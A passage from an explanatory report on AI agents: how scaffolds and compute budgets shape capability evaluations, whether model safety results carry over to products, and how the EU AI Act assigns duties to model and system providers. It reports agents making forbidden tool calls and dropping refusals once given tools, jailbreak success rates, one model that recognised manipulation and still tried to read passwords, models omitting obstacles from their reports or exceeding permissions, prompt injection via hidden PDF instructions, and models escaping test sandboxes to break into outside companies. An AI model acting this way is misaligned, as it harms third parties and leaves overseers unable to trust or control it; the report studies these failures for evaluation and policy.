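|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
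| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two coding benchmarks partly reflect their large starting budgets. On HealthBench, the starting budget was small, but extra tokens still produced almost no gain. The gains on the other benchmarks may be larger than an ordinary user would get, because models could submit many answers and one correct answer counted as a success. In half of the runs, the software also showed the model whether each answer was right.

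More reasoning does not always help. When Kapoor and colleagues raised models' reasoning settings, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons.

### What "this model cannot do X" means

One success in a fair test shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the model failed with a particular scaffold, set of tools, budget and number of attempts, on a particular date.

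Suppose the furniture maker wants to know whether the model behind its invoice program can reconcile a supplier's yearly statement with 300 invoices. The model fails all 20 attempts, and the company concludes that it can't do the job. But if the model's success rate were 5%, and attempts were independent, it would fail all 20 about 36% of the time. It's easy to check whether the figures balance, so someone could write a scaffold that makes 100 attempts and keeps one that balances. At the same 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 99.4%.

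The company could accurately conclude, "In November 2026, the model failed all 20 attempts with our current scaffold and a limit of one million tokens." This is less satisfying than "it can't", but the next person can use it to decide what to try.

Developers often leave out details of how they tested a model. *CT0* (2026) notes that OpenAI reports some cybersecurity scores by counting a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and that Anthropic reports them with extended reasoning. According to *CT0*, both companies omit the token limits, scaffolds and sampling settings that readers would need to reconstruct the scores. The companies were trying to measure the most a model could do, which is sensible for safety, but without those details a reader can't tell how close they came.

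AISI now tests leading models at several compute budgets and is working on ways to check whether more computation still lets them solve harder tasks. If it doesn't, a failure is better evidence of a real limit. That limit still applies to the scaffold tested, and a better scaffold could raise it.

### Safety margins and repeat tests

Since tests can underestimate a model, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Some safety policies have used a similar idea. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds. It also provided for follow-up tests to confirm that further safeguards weren't necessary.

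A margin of this kind depends on the test used to measure it. If a policy required stronger safeguards once a model could solve 90% of the 39 scientific tasks, GPT-5.4 would appear to be almost 40 points below the threshold with CORE-Agent but above it with Codex. Even a 30-point margin wouldn't have covered the difference.

Evaluators can also allow for progress over a set period. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development would pose a low risk of the kinds it studied. It based this partly on an aggressive extrapolation, over the next six months, of the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. METR acknowledged that a sudden break in the trend could undermine its judgement, and that the judgement relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and other matters.

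In cybersecurity, a larger token budget could use up such a margin. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had previously found that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, six months of progress would multiply the horizon by about 2.4, and it would take about 13 months to match the sevenfold increase from the larger budget.

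This comparison doesn't show that METR was wrong, because AISI's figures are for narrow cybersecurity tasks, while METR's are mainly for software work and used different budgets. When METR gave one coding agent four times as many tokens in a later test, its horizon barely changed. But a six-month margin is only safe if the original test already elicited most of the performance that a larger budget or better scaffold could.

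Repeat testing helps most when the developer knows when to do it. A developer knows when it has trained a new model, but someone else can publish a better scaffold at any time. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can retest the model and add restrictions. If it has released the weights, it can still retest but can't take back the copies.

Anthropic released a substantially different version of its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied capability levels to required protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets rules for Risk Reports, including their timing, publication and external review. An outside reviewer can question whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities,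 but can't test a scaffold that hasn't been written yet.

### Is more of the ability now in the weights?

AutoGPT had to prompt GPT-4 to plan, choose a command and criticise its own work. Developers now train models on long tasks with tools, so a much simpler scaffold may be enough. If so, elaborate scaffolds should add less with each generation of models, and more of a system's competence as an agent would lie in the model's weights.

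METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's general-purpose scaffolds and found no statistically significant difference in either case. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a basic loop in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex beat a more complex METR scaffold in only 14.5%. The products were at some disadvantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work, and METR ran its tests without any.

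Other gaps shrink when models get more time. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench with Codex than with a baseline scaffold. With 32 times the usual time limit, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini fell from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly made the models faster, which matters to a user with a deadline but is weak evidence that it gave them a new ability.

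The best evidence against the trend is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and files. Starace predicted in advance that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but they didn't. On the harder questions, the largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had a different web tool, so the structure of the loop may not explain the whole gap.

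GPT-5.4's 17 extra solved tasks with Codex support the same conclusion, but ARC-AGI-3 is a different case. The scaffold that raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 99.9% kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories, rather than supplying a strategy for puzzle games. OpenAI says it trains its models to work under those conditions, so the standard scaffold lacked something the model had learned to rely on.

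This suggests a way to reconcile the results. A good scaffold may now add little to a simple one that suits the model, but an unsuitable one can still hide much of what the model can do. Testing this explanation directly would require comparing versions of the same model with and without training on tool use, which none of these studies did.

Models can also write parts of their own scaffolds. In a further test, ARC Prize ran Astra in a more advanced scaffold that let it run code. Astra wrote planners, search programs and notes for individual games. For one maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving guards, so no human engineer had to write them. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

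A model released without a scaffold still doesn't act by itself, but the lack of a scaffold offers less protection than it did in 2023. A short loop that almost any programmer can write may now be enough to make the model a competent agent.

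## Does a safety result for a model hold for the product built on it?

A safety result for a model sometimes holds for the product built on it, but the product can be safer or less safe than tests of the model suggest. A developer can test a model thoroughly before anyone has written the scaffold, chosen the tools or set the permissions for the products that will use it. The scaffold, tools and permissions can each change what the model does and how much harm results.

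### What a model can't know about its own use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about AI safety by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the linked page or the attachment, which the model never receives. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

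Disinformation raises the same problem. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and the user could add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading information had 50 times the effect on vaccine hesitancy that false information had.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They think this argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks that trick the model. They also accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and want models to refuse to produce it.

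They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. They later agreed with a reader who pointed out that the model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nude images anyway, because this inconveniences far fewer users than refusing all emails. A refusal built into the model can therefore work without context if people can tolerate losing the whole category.

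Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that so many people believe the opposite because "it would be convenient for everyone if it were true". Companies could confidently decide whether a model was safe to release, and researchers could look for technical solutions. Companies would be liable only if their models' safety guarantees failed. This explanation is plausible, though they give no direct evidence for it. Developers also have a practical reason to test the model, because it may be the only part they have before their customers build anything.

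Their argument is weaker for some agents than for chatbots. If someone asks an agent to build a fake login page and email people a link to it, the model receives both halves of the attack. An attacker could avoid this by using one model for the email and another for the page. Still, a model connected to a mailbox and a browser often has more context for deciding whether to refuse than one in a chat window.

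Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI policy, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, while other safety measures belong in the system or in the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and don't consider work on models useless, and they mainly ask where people can judge safety, while O'Keefe asks where people can improve it. Suppose the provider of the model behind the furniture maker's invoice program trains it to ignore instructions hidden in PDFs. This helps every product that uses the model to read PDFs, so the model was a good place to intervene. But the provider still can't judge whether the invoice program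 is safe, because it doesn't know whether a successful attack would produce a wrong summary or a €5,000 payment.

### Testing a part before the whole exists

Engineers had to judge parts separately from products long before language models existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety work, which examines a general model's capabilities, from "downstream" work, which examines a product in the setting where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

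The car industry uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that engineers analyse without knowing the final product. McDermid and colleagues consider such analysis difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker could install at every wheel, at the rear wheels only, or in other arrangements. Covering all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

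McDermid and colleagues still see a role for tests of the model. They propose a safety case made of nested arguments. Evidence about a general model can support an argument about a model for a specific purpose, which supports an argument about the whole system. To connect the levels, engineers could take a known weakness of the model and ask what it would cause in the product. Engineers already use guide words such as "omission", "commission" and "too much" to find hazards in other systems, but McDermid and colleagues say that adapting this method to general-purpose AI needs more research.

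To apply the method to the invoice program, suppose the model misreads the total on 12 of 1,000 invoices. In the product, this could cause a missed payment (omission), a payment nobody owes (commission) or an overpayment (too much). If ordinary code compares each total with the purchase order and catches 11 of the 12 errors, one remains. If the scaffold instead has the same model check its own reading, the model may repeat its mistakes and catch far fewer.

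Engineers call it a common mode failure when two components fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues raise this concern about using one AI to vouch for another, especially if both learned from the same data.

They also note that traditional safety engineering may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while attempts to bypass an AI model's safety training can succeed at rates of tens of percent. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the product can do, which tests of the model mostly leave out.

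### Do refusals learned in chat persist?

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o's refusals in chat with its behaviour as an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the model operated a browser, direct requests succeeded 74% of the time and a combination of attacks succeeded 100% of the time. The survey also describes a model that refused every task in a set of malicious tasks in chat. A web agent that Chiang and colleagues built on that model failed to refuse 46.6% of the same tasks.

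The problem persisted in newer models. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 17,420 results. Each model acted as an assistant in a field such as finance or pharmaceuticals and had simulated tools, some of which returned sensitive data. Most scenarios included a request for forbidden data, often with a known trick for getting around refusals. A run counted as safe only if the model didn't attempt a forbidden tool call.

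With a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Claude was safe in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24%. Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools, so it might shrink in a product that can't work without them.

The wording of the system prompt also mattered. GPT-5.2 was safe in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt, 73% with a prompt to check that each action was authorised, and 16% with a prompt that encouraged tool use. Under that last prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, but in 211 of them it had already attempted a forbidden call, which a tester who read only the replies would have missed.

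These rates don't predict how often real users would experience such failures, because the scenarios were mostly adversarial. The scoring also wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs in which the request was legitimate, and 14.2% of such runs for DeepSeek V3.2.

It is harder to tell whether the problem comes from the tools themselves or from the wording of the requests, which may be the cause in the study by Gupta and colleagues. But when Cartagena and Teixeira compared requests that named tools with requests that only described a goal, they found no significant difference for five of their six models. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more direct evidence from identical prompts, which led to refusals in a text-only setting but to substantially more violations when tools were available.

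In each of their five models, Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that separated harmful requests from harmless ones in chat. This signal was significantly weaker in four of them when the models had tools. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Between a random unsafe run and a random safe run, the unsafe one had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

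Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in the fifth, mostly because the models stopped making calls. At least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, and it explains only part of the failure.

Refusal rates in chat also poorly predicted which model would be safer with tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, compared with 67% for Command R 7B, but its refusals failed to carry over to tool use about five times as often.

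Safety training can survive other changes better. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut, which found that safety training persisted when developers trained agents further to be helpful. However, the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between agents and chat.

Checking each tool call separately isn't always enough either. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Li and colleagues in which individually harmless calls combined into harmful sequences, and over 90% of these attacks succeeded.

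### When the product is safer than the model

A scaffold can also limit the effects of a model's failures. In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. They found no significant change in how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though they could have missed a small one. But with the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

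In one of these runs, the user asked Claude to ignore security policies. Claude identified this in its written reasoning as an attempt to manipulate it, but continued because "The tools have their own access controls built in". It then tried to read four passwords and keys. The software blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded. The model's output was therefore based on an assumption about the rest of the system that was true only of the version with that software.

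Companies that build models also add protections in their products. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the tests of the models overstate the problem in Codex.

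A company that connects the same models to its own scaffold doesn't automatically get those instructions. If the furniture maker did this, its invoice program might be more likely to report that it had checked an invoice without mentioning that the delivery record was missing. The company could write similar instructions, but it would have to test whether they worked in its own program.

Published safety figures are sometimes measured without the product's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond what it's allowed to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The 48% is useful for judging the older model, but it isn't an estimate of how often the product would do the same with its safeguards in place.

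### What companies publish about their agents

Developers often publish safety results in a *model card*, which describes a model's intended uses and test results, or in a *system card*, which in principle covers a larger system. The names aren't a reliable guide to what was tested, so a reader has to check what else was part of the system in each test. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is named after a model, but it includes tests of agents and a simulation of how OpenAI's own staff use Codex.

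In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues list agent-specific system cards for only four of 30 products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of their case studies counts only two.) They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the products and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers reported capability benchmark results for nine products, but often disclosed nothing about safety evaluations of those nine.

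The index is based on public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, so some companies may have run tests without publishing them, and others may have published more since. But the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found that developers shared plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent, for example, covers a product. As Staufer and colleagues describe it, the product works in a virtual computer with a browser and limited network access, and users must approve sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. OpenAI tested it for problems including jailbreaks, hallucinations and dangerous cyber abilities. The results are evidence about the agent with these tools and limits.

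OpenAI could test this product as a whole because it controls both the model and the scaffold. Many companies can't. HubSpot, for example, lets businesses build their own agents on OpenAI's models by filling in templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the businesses can't inspect the model. Almost all the products in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so for many of them the most detailed safety document available may be the one for the underlying model.

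### Which results carry over

A weakness found in a model is usually better evidence about the product built on it than a strength is. If a model leaves out obstacles or follows instructions hidden in documents, a company should expect the same in its product until tests show that the scaffold prevents it. If the model refuses harmful requests in chat, the company still needs to check whether it refuses them when it has tools.

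Results carry over best when they depend on little outside the model. If a provider measured how accurately its model reads invoices, the furniture maker can expect similar accuracy if its program sends similar documents in the same format with similar instructions. A finding that a model has memorised copyrighted text is relevant to every product that uses the model, although a filter may stop the text from reaching users. Child sexual abuse material is harmful in any product, but the model's refusal to produce it needs to be tested again when the model has tools.

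Refusals, protection of private data and honest reports about unfinished work need testing in the whole product, because the tools, system prompt and surrounding software can change them. The furniture maker could connect its complete invoice program to a dummy bank and give the program both genuine and forged invoices. It should read the program's replies and count both the payments the program tries to make and those that go through. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the system prompt, because a few sentences in a system prompt changed GPT-5.2's safety rate by 57 percentage points.

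## How does the EU AI Act divide an AI agent into a model and a system?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has no separate category for agents. It regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, and a typical agent is an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it. The company that trained the model and the company that built the agent can therefore have different duties for the same agent.

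The two sets of rules have different origins. The Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

### Where a model becomes a system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate ..." and may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

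This definition covers "varying levels" of autonomy but sets no threshold that separates agents from tools. Recommendations also count as outputs, so a program that only gives advice can be an AI system. Describing a product as a tool, even accurately, therefore doesn't exempt it from the Act.

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. A network that can only read invoices wouldn't qualify. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, as one that is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The furniture maker's invoice program does one job, so it is an ordinary AI system even if the model inside it is general-purpose.

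The line between model and system comes from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. According to this recital, models are essential components of AI systems but not AI systems on their own. They become systems when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. This one matters because a running model infers from its input how to generate content, so it arguably fits Article 3(1)'s definition of an AI system without any additions.

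Under the Act, a model with a chat window is already a system, even if it doesn't meet the working criteria for an agent. If a developer then adds a loop and a payment tool, the chatbot becomes an agent in the technical sense but stays in the same legal category. Recital 97 gives a user interface as an example of a component that turns a model into a system, but it doesn't specify the minimum a model needs. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a model is a system if its provider sells it with built-in web search but no chat window.

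The European Commission applies the same division in its official answer about agents. It considers agents AI systems because they usually have some form of interface, and says they typically contain at least a general-purpose model. It holds that the Act's definitions of a system and a model cover agents, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Nannini and colleagues think the EU AI Act deliberately has no category for agents, which spares lawmakers from updating the definition whenever software design changes. In their view, the legal duties that come with an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. Most agents have a similar internal design, so a company can learn little about its duties from the design alone.

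### Why the model rules cover tools too

Chapter V of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and give the companies that build on them information about what the models can and can't do. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A model can fall into this stricter group in two ways. The first is the compute presumption, which applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, regardless of any scaffold.

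The second route is a decision by the Commission, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission says such factors can be decisive.

Two models each trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would both fall below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission could still designate one of them if it can work through long tasks with tools, and not designate the other if it is good only at answering questions.

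Point (e) doesn't quite fit recital 97. A model on its own has no access to tools, so the criterion makes sense only if the Commission considers what people have connected to the model or are likely to connect to it. The Act still regulates the model, but some of the Commission's evidence comes from outside it.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet their duties under Chapter V, does this more explicitly. Under Measure 3.2, companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art evaluations of their models. Appendix 3.2 says testers should set up the model the way people are expected to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools. Appendix 1.3 lists things that can increase risk, including abilities, such as acting autonomously and planning far ahead, and circumstances, such as access to tools and the amount of human oversight.

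A signatory that expects its customers to build invoice programs should therefore test its model with something like a mailbox and a payment tool. The test could show that the model refuses a harmful request in chat but carries it out with tools. The test would still use a typical scaffold, and the Code doesn't make the model's provider responsible for the furniture maker's own payment limit.

### Two companies behind one invoice program

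Suppose one company trained the model, using more than 10^25 operations, and a second built the invoice program on it and sold the program to the furniture maker. Under the Act, the first company is the model's provider, the second is the AI system's provider, and the furniture maker is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

The model's provider must meet the duties in Chapter V, including those for systemic risk. It has to give the agent's provider enough information to understand the model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model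 itself and request access to it, including its source code.

The duties of the agent's provider depend mainly on what the program is for. Chapter III's demanding requirements apply only to *high-risk* systems, which are either certain safety-related products and components or systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk. Annex III doesn't list paying timber suppliers, so the invoice program is probably not high-risk.

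The program's provider still has some duties. Because the program writes to people at the timber supplier, Article 50 requires the provider to design it so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The provider must also avoid practices the Act prohibits, such as harmful manipulation.

Neither raising the payment limit from €5,000 to €5 million nor removing the clerk would by itself make the program high-risk. Autonomy is part of the Act's definition of an AI system and can count toward classifying a model as a systemic risk, but Annex III classifies systems by their use. The Act can therefore impose fewer duties for an agent that moves large sums unsupervised than for a program that only ranks job applicants for a human recruiter.

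Suppose the furniture maker starts selling kitchens on credit, and the agent's provider adds a feature that assesses whether private customers can repay. Nannini and colleagues list assessing creditworthiness as the use that makes a finance agent high-risk. The agent's provider would need, among other things, a risk management process, activity logs and evidence that the system is accurate. The furniture maker would also have duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system.

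The model's provider would also have to help the system's provider comply. Article 25(4), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs. The amendment also allows fines for breaching this duty.

The outcome is different if the furniture maker decides on its own to use the invoice program for credit checks. This changes the program's intended purpose, so the furniture maker can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1). The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it generally has to supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing.

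### Splitting a system into smaller ones

The agent's provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the credit feature into three programs that each look less important than the whole. One collects a customer's payment history, another calculates a score, and the third writes the offer.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to prevent this. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This includes agentic systems that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. Freshfields, another law firm, notes an exception for components that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. A program that only converts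 customers' letters to PDF might qualify, but the program that calculates the score would not.

Under this rule, a provider can't show that the whole system is low-risk by showing that each part is, an inference known as the fallacy of composition. The guidelines are still a draft, and even once final, they will not bind the courts. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

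### One company as both providers

If the company that trained the model also builds and sells the invoice program, it must meet the duties for both the model and the system, because under Recital 97 a model counts as being on the market when its provider sells it inside the provider's own system.

The 2026 amendment mainly changes who supervises such a company. Article 75 of the original *EU AI Act* gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" an AI system whose provider had also developed the model. The amended article makes the Office "exclusively competent" for these systems, and for systems whose provider belongs to the same *undertaking* (broadly, the same business group) as the model's provider. The stated reasons include coherence and clarity, since the Commission already has exclusive responsibility for the models.

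| Whose duties | Supervisor if the two providers are independent | Supervisor if they belong to the same group |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | AI Office | AI Office |
| The invoice program's provider | National authority | AI Office |
| The furniture maker, as deployer | National authority | National authority |

If the model's provider bought the agent's provider, the AI Office would take over supervision of the invoice program from a national authority, even if the software stayed the same. The Office could then examine the model and its scaffold together. The furniture maker's national authority would still supervise the furniture maker, because the Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

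*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the new rules on written agreements affect arrangements between companies in the same group as well as those with outside suppliers.

The AI Office's exclusive role has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI related to products covered by specific EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and for AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. For example, if a bank trained its own model and built a credit agent on it, a national authority would probably supervise the agent.

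The AI Office also supervises any AI system built into an online platform or search engine designated as "very large" under EU law, even if an unrelated company trained the model. The Office could therefore supervise a shopping agent inside a very large online marketplace, while a national authority supervised the same agent on a small retailer's website.

A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can still ask the Office to investigate a system that the authority no longer supervises. The Office must reply within four months, saying what it plans to do or why it will not act.

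### New dates and a code for agentic AI

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the uses in Annex III, such as credit checks, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

As a result, in December 2026 the AI Office can already enforce the duties of the model's provider, but a company that built a credit agent on the model has another year before the high-risk requirements apply.

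That company may have even longer, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date generally has to comply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The test of significant change is difficult to apply to an agent, because its provider could replace the model with a much more capable one without changing the scaffold, and the amendment has no specific rule on whether that is a significant change in design.

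The amendment names agents in one place, its new Annex XIV. The annex lists codes for the independent bodies that check some high-risk systems before sale, which they use to specify the types of AI they are applying to assess. Code AIH 0401 covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI".

This doesn't make "agent" a legal category with its own duties. The Annex doesn't define agentic AI, and the code describes an assessor's field of expertise. The code also overlaps awkwardly with AIH 0301, which covers systems based on general-purpose models. Most current agents are based on such models, so AIH 0301 arguably already covers them.

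The code won't affect the credit agent. Among the uses in Annex III, these outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, so the agent's provider would do the assessment itself. AIH 0401 is more likely to apply to an agent inside a medical device.

### When the model and the system get opposite answers

Since the Act has separate tests for models and systems, all four combinations are possible:

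| | Built on a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Built on a small model trained for this task only |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks private customers' credit** | Chapter V for the model, Chapter III for the system | Chapter III for the system only |
| **Pays suppliers' invoices** | Chapter V for the model, lighter duties for the system | Lighter duties for the system only |

The provider of a model can correctly say that the model isn't an AI system and so can't be a high-risk one, but this doesn't exempt the credit agent that another company builds on it. The model's status may matter little to the system. In the top right cell, a small network that only calculates credit scores falls outside Chapter V, yet the product that contains it has to meet all the high-risk requirements.

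Conversely, the company that sells the invoice program can correctly say that it isn't high-risk, but the model inside may still be subject to the strictest duties in Chapter V. Those duties exist because of everything people could do with the model, and paying for timber is a tiny part of that. "Our AI is not high-risk under the AI Act" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "our AI is not an agent", because the listener needs to know what the speaker means by "our AI".

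Nannini and colleagues advise companies to start with a full list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the invoice program, the list would include the mailbox, the bank account and the people at the timber supplier, none of which appear in a description of the model.

A list like this can quickly become outdated. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that AI has clear limits when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards and that each company's role is clear. They call these assumptions "brittle" for agents, which can adapt and act on their own. They also argue that agents worsen an existing problem, which is that the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer each lack information the others have. The model's provider may know how often the model misreads totals, but only the furniture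 maker may know that someone connected the program to a second bank account last week.

The written agreements under Article 25(4) should help with this, but only for high-risk systems. For an ordinary invoice program, the agent's provider has to rely on the model provider's general documentation and whatever else the two companies agree to share. The EU says its rules are adequate, but Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far regulators' powers extend after AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests.

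## What can fall outside both the model rules and the system rules?

The AI Act's model rules and system rules together cover most agents that people can buy. But the agents behind the break-ins that Soares describes were running in their developers' own tests, and people disagree about whether either set applied to them. Gaps can also arise when a seller leaves something out of a product's description, or when part of an agent comes from a company that makes neither models nor AI systems.

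### Agents under test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models, including OpenAI's flagship Sol, escaped a secure test environment and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

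Each test connected a model to software and tools, so the result would normally count as an AI system under the Act. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before anyone puts a system or model on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. If a developer planned only a simulated test, its lawyers could argue that no real-world test took place, even though the test had real victims.

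The model rules are more likely to apply, but their reach is disputed too. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Soares also reports the Commission's position that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until they retire the model.

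The wording of the Act partly supports both positions. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, which suggests that the duties begin before release. But Article 3(3) defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market, so a company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff may never become its provider. The Commission's case is therefore strongest for a model that was already on sale when its developer tested it, and weakest for one the developer never intends to sell.

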